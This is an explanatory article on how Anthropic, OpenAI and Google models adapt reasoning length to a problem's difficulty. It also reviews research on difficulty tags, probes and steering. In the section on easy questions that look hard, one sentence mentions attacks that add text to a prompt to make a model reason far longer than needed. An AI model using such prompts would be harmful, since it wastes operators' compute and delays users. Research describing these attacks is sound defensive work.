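Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell models that adjust how long they reason to suit the problem. The companies usually call reasoning "thinking". In their product guides and announcements, they explain how to use this feature but say little about how they trained the models to do it. Customers get an effort setting and some advice on wording their prompts, but the companies don't mention in these documents a difficulty label that a user could read or replace, like AdaCtrl's tags.

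### Claude's adaptive thinking

Anthropic introduced what it calls adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. According to the head of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, the model now sets how much it reasons instead of using a fixed budget (Fortune, 2026).

According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude weighs the complexity of each request and decides whether reasoning would improve the answer. Claude may answer a simple factual question without a reasoning trace, but it produces one for a multistep mathematics problem or a tricky bug. When Claude uses tools, it can also reason after each result, so a task that looked easy at first can get more reasoning later.

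The effort setting changes how readily Claude reasons and how deeply:

| Effort | When Claude reasons | How deeply |
|---|---|---|
| low | Skips simple tasks | As little as possible |
| medium | May skip simple questions | Moderately |
| high | Almost always | Deeply on complex tasks |
| xhigh | Always | Deeply, with extended exploration |
| max | Always | Without any limit on depth |

Anthropic calls the effort setting "soft guidance", and it doesn't stand for a specific number of tokens. Customers can cap the length of the whole response, but if the reasoning uses up the cap, they get no answer. Anthropic says the effort value becomes part of the prompt. Claude therefore probably reads it as text, much as OpenAI's gpt-oss models read a line such as "Reasoning: low".

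Customers can't turn off adaptive thinking in Claude Fable 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists the default effort level as high for Fable 5.2 and Sonnet 5.5 and medium for Opus 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. The same effort level can mean different amounts of thinking in different models, according to Anthropic's Chinese-language guide to prompting Claude Fable 5.1.

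These guides don't explain how Claude estimates complexity, how Anthropic trained it to do so, or how often the estimate is right.

### From GPT-5's router to GPT-5.1

At launch, GPT-5 combined a fast model for most questions, a reasoning model for harder ones, and a router that chose between them, according to OpenAI's system card. The router based its choice on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools, and "explicit intent", such as a user writing "think hard about this". OpenAI thus treated the phrase as a request, separate from the router's estimate of complexity.

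OpenAI kept training the router on signals that included when users switched models, which responses they preferred, and whether answers were correct. These signals are imperfect measures of whether a question needed reasoning. A user may switch to the fast model out of impatience, and a correct answer from one model doesn't show whether the other would have answered correctly too.

OpenAI planned to combine the models into one, and GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, was a partial step toward that. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), the fast model, GPT-5.1 Instant, could now decide to reason before answering a harder question, and GPT-5.1 Thinking varied its reasoning time more than its predecessor. The router remained, and OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1 Instant and GPT‑5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) says that GPT-5.1 Auto would still send each query to the most suitable model. The router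 could therefore judge a question's difficulty before the model that received the question judged it again.

OpenAI compared the old and new Thinking models on what it calls a representative distribution of ChatGPT tasks, with both at the Standard setting. The new one was roughly twice as fast on the fastest tasks and twice as slow on the slowest. The announcement's text gives no percentages, but its chart did, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, reproduces a description of it:

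| Percentile of task difficulty | Change in tokens from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|
| 10th | −57% |
| 30th | −31% |
| 50th | 0% |
| 70th | +21% |
| 90th | +71% |

These figures fit OpenAI's summary, since responses are 2.3 times shorter at one end and 1.7 times longer at the other. They are weaker evidence that the model judges difficulty well. OpenAI doesn't say how it measured difficulty, but it refers to the "fastest" and "slowest" tasks, so it may have ranked tasks by response time. If it ranked each model's responses separately, the chart would show only that GPT-5.1's response lengths vary more than the other model's. The comparison also leaves out accuracy.

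Greater variation can increase total token use. Suppose five tasks at these percentiles took GPT-5 100, 300, 1,000, 3,000 and 10,000 tokens, a total of 14,400. With the changes in the table, GPT-5.1 would use about 22,000 tokens, or 53% more, because the increase for the longest response is far larger than the savings on the short ones.

OpenAI says in *Introducing GPT‑5.1 for developers* (2025) that it "overhauled" how it trained GPT-5.1 to think, but doesn't describe the new training. It gives one example, in which both GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 were asked, at medium effort, for a command that lists installed software packages. GPT-5 used about 250 tokens and GPT-5.1 about 50.

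OpenAI's current guide, which covers GPT-6.2, describes the effort setting as guidance on how much the model should think. The models also adapt to the task, using fewer tokens on simple tasks and reasoning more on complex ones. They may generate from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem. GPT-6.2 no longer accepts the setting "none", and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* recommends "low" in its place and "medium" for new projects. Customers can ask both GPT-6.2 and Claude Fable 5.2 for less reasoning, but neither model has a setting that turns it off.

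### Gemini's dynamic thinking

Google calls the same idea dynamic thinking. *Gemini thinking* says that, by default, Gemini models adjust their reasoning to the complexity of the request. With Gemini 2.5, customers could also set a token budget, or enter −1 to let the model decide how much to reason. A version of *Gemini thinking* for another programming interface says that the model may use more or fewer tokens than the budget.

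Gemini 3 replaced these budgets with thinking levels. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says that a level controls the maximum depth of reasoning and calls the levels "relative allowances". A maximum would let the model keep its reasoning short on easy problems at any level. However, one of Google's tables marks only the "high" level as dynamic, so it is unclear how much the models adapt at lower levels. Even at "minimal", a model may still reason briefly on complex tasks.

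Gemini 4 Neon, released in November 2026, has four thinking levels, which Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* lists as low, medium, high and extra-high. The default is high. Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* says the levels "scale steadily". That phrase describes the steps between levels but not how the model treats easy and hard problems at the same level.

Google also advises customers to match the setting to the task. Its example of an easy task, which needs no reasoning, is asking where DeepMind was founded. Its medium example is comparing electric and hybrid cars, and its hard example, which calls for maximum reasoning, is the first problem of AIME 2025. That problem is hard for most people, but GPT-5.1 had already scored 94% on AIME 2025 at high effort. Customers who follow this example may therefore pay for maximum reasoning on a problem that is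 easy for current models.

### One setting, many lengths

Reasoning length depends on both the model's self-estimate and the effort setting, which tells the model how much reasoning the customer is willing to pay for. These invented token counts show how the two might combine:

| Effort | Date of a famous battle | Long proof |
|---|---|---|
| low | 0 | 2,000 |
| medium | 0 | 5,000 |
| high | 100 | 12,000 |

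Each increase in effort lengthens the reasoning on the proof, but only the highest setting affects the reasoning on the date. Anthropic's *Effort* describes similar behaviour in Claude. At low effort, Claude still reasons about sufficiently difficult problems, but less than it would at higher effort.

Outside measurements fit this description. Patel and colleagues found that token use rose with difficulty at every effort setting. In a small test by the software vendor Raindrop, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 60 reasoning tokens at low effort and 144 at max on three easy mathematics problems. Even the average at max was far below the tens of thousands of tokens that OpenAI says complex problems can take.

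Estimating difficulty for itself doesn't fully stop a model from overthinking easy tasks at a high effort setting, though. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* says that on routine work at higher effort, the model can deliberate more than the task needs. Anthropic's training page *What does Claude's effort setting control* says one sign of too much effort is a model that reaches a correct answer, keeps checking it, and talks itself out of it. Caldarella and colleagues found the same fault in a third of Qwen3's attempts at AIME problems.

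Besides reasoning, effort affects how many files Claude reads, how many tools it uses, and how many steps it takes before reporting back, as Hallie (2026) explains in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*. Comparing total tokens or running time at two effort settings therefore doesn't isolate the length of the reasoning.

Outside researchers can measure how long a model reasons, because all three companies report the number of reasoning tokens in each response. They could compare those numbers with the model's pass rates on the same problems. But the companies don't show customers the full reasoning trace, so researchers can't check it for remarks about difficulty. Claude Fable 5.2 also doesn't allow users to write the opening words of its reply, so researchers can't use Liu and colleagues' method of supplying a difficulty judgement.

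### Asking for more or less thinking

Anthropic tells customers to choose an effort level first and to adjust the prompt only if Claude still reasons too often or too rarely. To encourage reasoning, it suggests the prompt "This task involves multistep reasoning. Think carefully before responding." The first sentence of that prompt nearly states the task's difficulty and the second is an instruction to think carefully, but Anthropic gives no results for either sentence alone.

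To reduce reasoning, Anthropic suggests instructing Claude to reason only when this will meaningfully improve the answer, and adding, "When in doubt, respond directly." Customers can also adjust reasoning for a single message by including "Please think hard before responding" or "Answer directly without deliberating." Anthropic cautions that results may depend on the exact wording, and recommends comparing token use and answer quality with and without the added text.

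A phrase's effect can also change from one model to the next. Claude Fable 5.1 usually followed an instruction to answer without deliberating. In Anthropic's tests, such an instruction did not stop Fable 5.2 from reasoning at medium effort or above, and Anthropic tells customers in the migration guide to delete it and lower the effort setting instead.

Raindrop's test compared effort wording with effort settings. It didn't include any statements about difficulty. The added text was "Think hard about this problem. Be thorough and check your work carefully." The table gives average tokens on the three easy problems:

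| Model and effort | Total, plain | Total, "think hard" | Reasoning, plain | Reasoning, "think hard" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low | 212 | 320 | 60 | 114 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 283 | 422 | 144 | 210 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 424 | 704 | 42 | 54 |

At low effort, the phrase raised Sol's reasoning to about the level of the high setting without the phrase (113 tokens). By contrast, only 12 of Claude's 280 extra tokens were reasoning tokens, and the rest were in the visible answer. Raindrop suggests that Opus moves some of its reasoning into the answer when told to think harder. But the prompt also asked the model to be thorough, and a longer explanation would satisfy that request without any further reasoning.

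In 23 of 26 combinations of model and effort setting, "think hard" produced more total tokens in the user's message than in the system prompt, which contains the developer's standing instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high effort, the totals were 1,383 in the user's message and 1,120 in the system prompt. An instruction to keep the reasoning brief also worked better in the user's message, with 552 tokens compared with 805.

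Raindrop doesn't report accuracy. Carlon and colleagues did measure it in their much larger test of effort wording, but on an open model.

### A lower default in Claude Code

In spring 2026, Claude Code users complained that Claude's work had gotten worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes, including a lower default effort.

When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, it set Claude Code's default effort to high. Some users then reported that the model occasionally thought for so long that the program seemed to freeze. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results on most tasks but was much faster, so the company made it the default on March 4. Users soon said that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic restored the high default on April 7 and called the switch to medium "the wrong tradeoff".

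The other two changes make it hard to tell how much of the decline in quality came from lower effort. From March 26, a bug repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. On April 16, Anthropic added an instruction that limited the text between tool uses to 25 words and most final responses to 100. One evaluation later showed that this instruction caused a 3% drop. But neither change can explain the first complaints, which Anthropic was already investigating in early March.

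Opus 4.6 already had adaptive thinking when the default setting was lowered. If the model's own estimate of difficulty had fully made up for the lower setting on hard tasks, the change would have saved tokens on easy tasks and done little harm elsewhere. The complaints suggest that the estimate didn't fully make up for it, though Anthropic hasn't published results by difficulty.

Users could raise the effort themselves in Claude Code. Anthropic added notices at startup and a more visible control, but most people stayed on medium. According to Fortune, in mid-April Pro subscribers using Claude's desktop version or Cowork, another Anthropic product, couldn't change the default.

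## What happens when the difficulty estimate is wrong

A wrong estimate of difficulty can waste tokens on an easy problem or cut short the reasoning on a hard one. AdaCtrl makes it possible to measure both effects directly, because a user can insert a difficulty tag instead of letting the model write its own. The complaints about Claude Code's lower default effort don't show how large either effect is.

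### Forcing one tag on every problem

Huang and colleagues tested both of their trained models three ways: with the model choosing its own tag, with [Easy] forced on every problem, and with [Hard] forced on every problem. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of tokens in the whole response in brackets:

| Model and tag | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
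| 7B, own tag | 21.3% (16,890) | 19.2% (15,749) | 74.0% (3,196) | 91.0% (349) |
| 7B, forced [Easy] | 14.6% (1,652) | 10.0% (896) | 70.8% (653) | 90.8% (314) |
| 7B, forced [Hard] | 21.7% (17,563) | 22.1% (16,115) | 71.2% (5,960) | 92.6% (2,058) |
| 14B, own tag | 34.6% (15,173) | 25.8% (14,477) | 79.2% (3,210) | 94.1% (316) |
| 14B, forced [Easy] | 15.8% (1,395) | 11.3% (985) | 75.4% (578) | 94.3% (285) |
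| 14B, forced [Hard] | 36.3% (15,005) | 26.3% (14,564) | 74.4% (5,321) | 93.3% (2,598) |

On AIME 2024, forcing the [Easy] label shortened the 7-billion-parameter model's responses by 90% and cut its accuracy by about a third. The same label cut the 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy by more than half. On GSM8K, forcing the [Hard] label made responses about six times as long for the smaller model and eight times as long for the larger one.

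Huang and colleagues summarise these results by saying that [Easy] lowers accuracy on all four sets and [Hard] raises it on most, but there are exceptions. Of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, the larger model answered three more correctly when [Easy] was forced than with its own tags, and ten fewer when [Hard] was forced. Both models also lost accuracy on MATH-500 with [Hard].

A tag forced on a whole test set is wrong for only some of its problems. [Hard] is usually right on the AIME, where nearly every problem is hard for these models, and [Easy] is usually right on GSM8K. The closest thing to a test of false labels is therefore forcing [Easy] on the AIME and [Hard] on GSM8K. The smaller model already wrote [Hard] on about 98% of its AIME 2025 responses, so forcing that tag changed the label on only about four of 240. The model got seven more responses right, so chance must account for some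 of the gain.

On the AIME, a false [Easy] tag brings the trained model's accuracy and output length close to what they were before training. The original 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 11.3% on AIME 2024 with 1,806 tokens, and the trained model scored 14.6% with 1,652 under forced [Easy]. The trained model still adjusts a little to the problem despite the tag. With forced [Easy], it wrote five times as much on AIME 2024 as on GSM8K, but this was a tenth of what it wrote with its own tags.

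The wrong tag does this much damage because the model has learned to follow it. By contrast, when Huang and colleagues told a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on S1.1 to limit its answer to 500 tokens, it still averaged 18,026 tokens on AIME 2024. That was only 5% fewer than without the instruction, and accuracy hardly changed. An instruction with so little effect can't do much harm when it is wrong, but it also saves few tokens. The opening sentences that Liu and colleagues wrote for models without special training had an intermediate effect, and cut fewer tokens when they misstated the difficulty.

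### What a false [Hard] tag does to an easy problem

The smaller model tags about 76% of MATH-500 problems [Easy] and the rest [Hard]. Forcing [Hard] on every problem took nine times as many tokens as forcing [Easy] and gave nearly the same accuracy, 71.2% compared with 70.8%. Using the model's own tags gave 74.0%. The larger model also did best with its own tags.

To find out why [Hard] lowered accuracy, Huang and colleagues took the problems that each model had tagged [Easy] for itself and compared those answers with the ones it gave under forced [Hard]:

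| Model | Wrong with own [Easy], right with forced [Hard] | Right with own [Easy], wrong with forced [Hard] | Lost after first reaching the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 27 | 47 | 32 of 47 |
| 14B | 18 | 38 | 27 of 38 |

Some of these changes are due to chance, but chance alone should produce about as many gains as losses. It would produce a split at least as uneven as 47 to 27 only about 3% of the time, and one at least as uneven as 38 to 18 about 1% of the time, so the longer responses probably lowered accuracy.

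In about 70% of the lost problems, the model found the right answer and then abandoned it. The [Hard] tag encourages this by prompting extra checks, each of which is another opportunity to go wrong. Huang and colleagues give an example, although in this case the model keeps the right answer. Asked for the base-2 logarithm of 64, the model uses 252 and 386 tokens in two responses tagged [Easy] and 1,144 in one tagged [Hard]. In the longer response, it comments that logarithms can be tricky, finds the answer (six), double-checks it, and then considers what it would do if it had forgotten the powers of two.

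If the smaller model had stopped at the right answer in all 32 cases, it would have scored 77.6% with forced [Hard], higher than its score with its own tags. Stopping there every time would require an answer key, and stopping early might also have raised the score with its own tags. Still, much of the accuracy lost to a false [Hard] tag comes from continuing past the right answer, so a rule for when to stop might recover some of it.

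The 27 gains are problems that the smaller model called easy, got wrong in a short response, and solved in a long one. Some are probably due to chance, and others to the model underestimating the difficulty. The model's tags matched its pass rate 87.8% of the time on MATH-500, which leaves about 61 mismatches in 500. Huang and colleagues report this figure to answer the concern that the model may call hard problems easy, but it combines that error with the opposite one, calling easy problems hard. Separate counts would be useful because AdaCtrl's rewards come close to favouring a false [Easy] tag on some problems, and the model can't change its tag once it has written it.

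### What each error costs

A false [Easy] tag saves tokens and may lose correct answers. A false [Hard] tag spends tokens and may or may not gain any. One way to compare the two is to ask how much accuracy the extra tokens buy when [Hard] replaces [Easy]:

gain per 1,000 tokens = accuracy gained in percentage points ÷ thousands of extra tokens

For the smaller model on AIME 2024, this is 7.09 ÷ 15.91, or 0.45 points. The last column of the table gives a rough 95% range, calculated from the published scores as if every response were independent:

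| Model and test set | Accuracy gained | Extra tokens | Gain per 1,000 tokens | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | 7.1 points | 15,911 | 0.45 | 0.0 to 0.9 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | 20.4 points | 13,610 | 1.50 | 0.9 to 2.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 1.8 points | 1,744 | 1.04 | −0.2 to 2.3 |
| 14B, GSM8K | −1.0 points | 2,313 | −0.42 | −1.2 to 0.4 |

The extra tokens clearly helped only the larger model on the AIME. For the smaller model, the gain per token looks higher on grade-school arithmetic than on competition problems, but the ranges overlap so much that the order could easily be reversed. The AIME figures come from only 30 problems, so they are even less certain as a guide to competition problems in general.

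An average also hides how the gain changes as a response gets longer. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tested two 32-billion-parameter models, mainly on 60 AIME problems. The DeepSeek-R1 model scored 37.8% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, 46.5% with 4,000, 50.2% with 6,000 and 53.8% with 8,000. The gain per 1,000 tokens was about 4.4 points between 2,000 and 4,000 tokens, and under 2 points in each later step. If AdaCtrl's models behave similarly, a tag for medium difficulty might keep a good part of the gain from [Hard] with much shorter responses.

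Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on the price of tokens and the value of a correct answer:

net gain from [Hard] = value of a correct answer × accuracy gained − price of the extra tokens

Suppose 1,000 tokens cost a tenth of a cent. The next table uses the measured differences to give the average net gain per question, in cents, for two invented values of a correct answer:

| Model and test set | Correct answer worth 10 cents | Correct answer worth $1 |
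|---|---|---|
| 7B, AIME 2024 | −0.9 | +5.5 |
| 14B, AIME 2024 | +0.7 | +19.1 |
| 7B, GSM8K | 0.0 | +1.6 |
| 14B, GSM8K | −0.3 | −1.2 |

Falsely labeling AIME problems easy saves the smaller model's owner almost a cent per question if a correct answer is worth ten cents, but costs 5.5 cents per question if a correct answer is worth a dollar. The owner breaks even when a correct answer is worth about 220 times the cost of 1,000 tokens, or about 67 times for the larger model. If a wrong answer also does damage, avoiding it makes a correct answer worth more, so a false [Easy] tag is more expensive.

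Overestimating difficulty is also easier to notice than underestimating it. Unnecessary reasoning increases the bill and the wait, but a wrong answer given after too little reasoning looks much like a correct one.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, use the same trade-off to choose between models. Their pool has two 7-billion-parameter models and gpt-oss-20b at low, medium and high effort. A linear probe for each option predicts its chance of success from activations recorded before the model writes anything. For each question, the router picks the option with the highest value of

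predicted chance of success − λ × cost

where λ is larger when cost matters more. On the MATH problems, the router matched the 92% accuracy of gpt-oss-20b at high effort for about 70% less. On GSM8K, it settled on a small mathematics model that scored 94.5% for $0.34, while gpt-oss-20b at high effort scored 94.4% for $2.40.

The router works well only when its predictions are good, and these became less reliable as gpt-oss-20b reasoned more. Given one problem that the model solved and one that it failed, the probe ranked them correctly 78% of the time at low effort and 64% at high effort. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

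These averages don't show which problems the losses come from. If reasoning length matters mainly on partially solvable problems, as He and colleagues found, a wrong label should do most of its harm on those problems. On other problems, it should mainly change the number of tokens used.

### Easy questions that look hard

A forced tag is an error the experimenter introduces, but models also make their own errors, some because of how a question is worded. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* includes 812 trivial counting questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One resembles the birthday paradox but only asks how many rooms there are. Of the 812 questions, 92 have no added text, and the rest contain one to seven distracting mathematical statements.

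The researchers varied reasoning length in two ways. In one set-up, they gave the model a token budget and told it to use all of it. In the other, they left the length to the model and ranked five responses to each question from shortest to longest. The first set-up is close to a false "hard" label, since the model has to reason at length on a trivial question.

The misjudgement is visible in the reasoning traces, which typically begin by comparing the problem to a known paradox and then apply the elaborate method that suits the real one. With assigned budgets, more reasoning lowered the accuracy of the Claude models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B but raised that of OpenAI's models and Qwen3-32B. When the models set their own reasoning length, Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek-R1 were again less accurate in their longer responses, while o3's accuracy stayed about the same. All nine models in the study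 date from 2025, and newer ones may behave differently.

The study also includes similar counting questions without the framing of a famous paradox. In one, the model is told that you have an apple and an orange, then given irrelevant statements about probability, and then asked how many fruits you have. Adding more of these statements made the traces longer and the answers less accurate, though the question was no harder. On the paradox questions, adding them tended to raise accuracy, apparently because they hid the resemblance to the paradox.

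When the questions without the famous framing included five distracting statements, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% in its shortest responses to 30% in its longest. This drop appeared only when the model set its own length, so the long responses may have resulted from confusion as much as they caused it. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% whether or not it set its own length, which is better evidence that the extra reasoning lowered accuracy.

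Longer reasoning did no such harm on GSM8K and three other sets of ordinary arithmetic problems. Overestimating the difficulty of an easy problem therefore seems to mostly waste tokens, unless the question contains something that can mislead the model. Underestimating difficulty has a similar risk, since irrelevant passages in Akimitsu's economics problems did the most damage where models had rated the problem easy. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes attacks that exploit this weakness by adding text to a prompt to make a model reason far longer than it needs to.

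A model may also reason too long because the length of its reasoning tracks how hard people find a problem. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues studied gpt-oss-20b on problems from the American Mathematics Competitions (AMC), school contests whose difficulty labels come from students' results. The model wrote more on problems that students found hard, including problems well within its ability, and the link was stronger at higher reasoning effort.

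The researchers conclude that response length reflects how hard a problem is for people more than how likely the model is to fail. But responses also got longer as the model's success rate fell. And a problem that students find hard may take more steps to solve, in which case the extra tokens aren't a mistake.

### Pushing a model towards "easier"

*LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (Lugoloobi and Russell, 2025), an earlier study, changed the difficulty estimate inside the model instead of in its text, and its results seem to conflict with those from the forced tags. Lugoloobi and Russell trained linear probes on 60 models to predict human difficulty labels for AMC problems. The best probe's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the labels.

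The weights of such a probe define a direction in the model's activations that runs from easy to hard. Lugoloobi and Russell shifted the activations of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B along this direction while it worked on MATH-500, by amounts from −3 (towards easy) to +3 (towards hard). Shifting towards easy shortened responses and improved accuracy at every level of predicted difficulty, most of all at −3. Shifting towards hard lengthened responses and mostly lowered accuracy, though a shift of +1 improved it on the hard problems.

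Forcing [Easy] on AdaCtrl's models lowered accuracy on hard problems, but in this paper a shift towards "easy" raised it. The paper's main example suggests why. The problem is to find how many positive numbers are in a list if they add up to 96, their squares to 144 and their cubes to 216. The answer is 64, with each number equal to 1.5. With no shift, and again at +3, the model repeated one meaningless word until it reached the length limit. At −3, it wrote some Python code and answered 64.

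The long response in this example contained no useful reasoning, so shortening it did no harm. AdaCtrl's long responses to AIME problems do contain useful reasoning, because training on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and then on correct answers taught the model to make use of the extra length. A signal that shortens responses should therefore help a model when the extra length is filler and hurt it when the length is needed to solve the problem. Even AdaCtrl's models sometimes did better with less reasoning, since they failed some problems under forced [Hard] that they otherwise solved.

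AdaCtrl's tag and the probe's direction may also represent different things. The tag is a word that the model learned to connect with a style of answer. The probe's direction comes from human labels and may carry other information correlated with them. Shifting the activations towards "easy" also made the model write more Python, which might have helped regardless of how the shift affected the model's estimate of difficulty. Shifting them by the same amount in a random direction would help distinguish these explanations. Lugoloobi and Russell tested steering only on this model and note that the effects may not carry over to others.

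### Labels that go out of date

A difficulty estimate can also start out right and become wrong as the model improves. Lugoloobi and Russell trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model with a version of GRPO on 8,890 MATH problems, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 64.7% to a peak of 76.2%. They saved a copy of the model at every step and trained new probes on each copy, some to predict human difficulty labels for AMC problems and others to predict GSM8K difficulty labels based on earlier language models' success rates.

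The probes for human labels stayed about as accurate or improved, while those for model-based labels got up to 50% worse in the early and middle layers. Test accuracy tended to be above its general upward trend at steps where the probes for human labels were stronger, and below it where the probes for model-based labels were stronger.

Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that difficulty labels based on models' performance become less accurate as models improve. This is plausible, but their experiment applied the two kinds of label to different problems, and the model-based labels were harder to predict from the start. The experiment also measures how well a probe can recover a label from the activations, not whether the label is still accurate.

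Studies that measure success directly give better evidence. *A Step Harder, Not a Step Too Far* (2026) tracks a model's success rate on 1,495 GSM8K problems during GRPO training. The average rose from 65.5% to 79.8%, and the rate for half of the problems changed by at least 12.5 percentage points from start to finish. Difficulty labels assigned before training would therefore overstate how hard the set was for the trained model.

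Individual problems moved back and forth. The researchers sorted them into five bands of difficulty, and more than 80% of those that left their first band later returned to it. Some of this movement is probably noise. If each rate comes from eight attempts, as the 12.5-point step suggests, one lucky or unlucky answer is enough to produce that step, but noise can't explain the rise in the average.

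Difficulty labels from another model can be too low or too high for the model in training. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares the error rates of a model in training with those of an outside model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on the same problems. The outside model's error rates were lower than the trained model's before GRPO and higher afterwards.

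Updating difficulty estimates frequently helps only if the estimation method keeps up with changes in the model. *DARE* (2026) compares several such methods during the training of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. All the existing methods, including one that uses the model's current uncertainty, had growing errors after about 40 steps.

A difficulty estimate can become wrong as the model changes. Shen and colleagues calculate DAST's token budgets before training, and When2Think compares each attempt with the pass rate of a frozen copy of the model. If the model improves, both methods will overestimate the difficulty of some problems. AdaCtrl avoids this during training by recalculating its target tag from every new group of 16 attempts. But the tags the finished model writes reflect what it could do when training stopped, so some may become wrong if a user gives it new tools or trains it further.

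As a model trains, a label that only ranks problems by difficulty should stay useful for longer than one that states a pass rate. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) tracks the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B at each difficulty level labeled in a data set. The gaps between levels grew before they settled, but easier levels kept higher accuracy throughout training, so the order of the levels stayed useful even as the accuracy at each level changed. AdaCtrl's two tags require the model to know the cutoff between easy and hard problems as well as their order.

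Which problems are hard for a model can change without any training. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised gpt-oss-20b from low to high effort, the correlation between its predicted difficulty and the students' fell from about 0.65 to 0.45, as the model solved more of the problems that students find hard. A pass rate measured at low effort therefore no longer applies once someone raises the setting.
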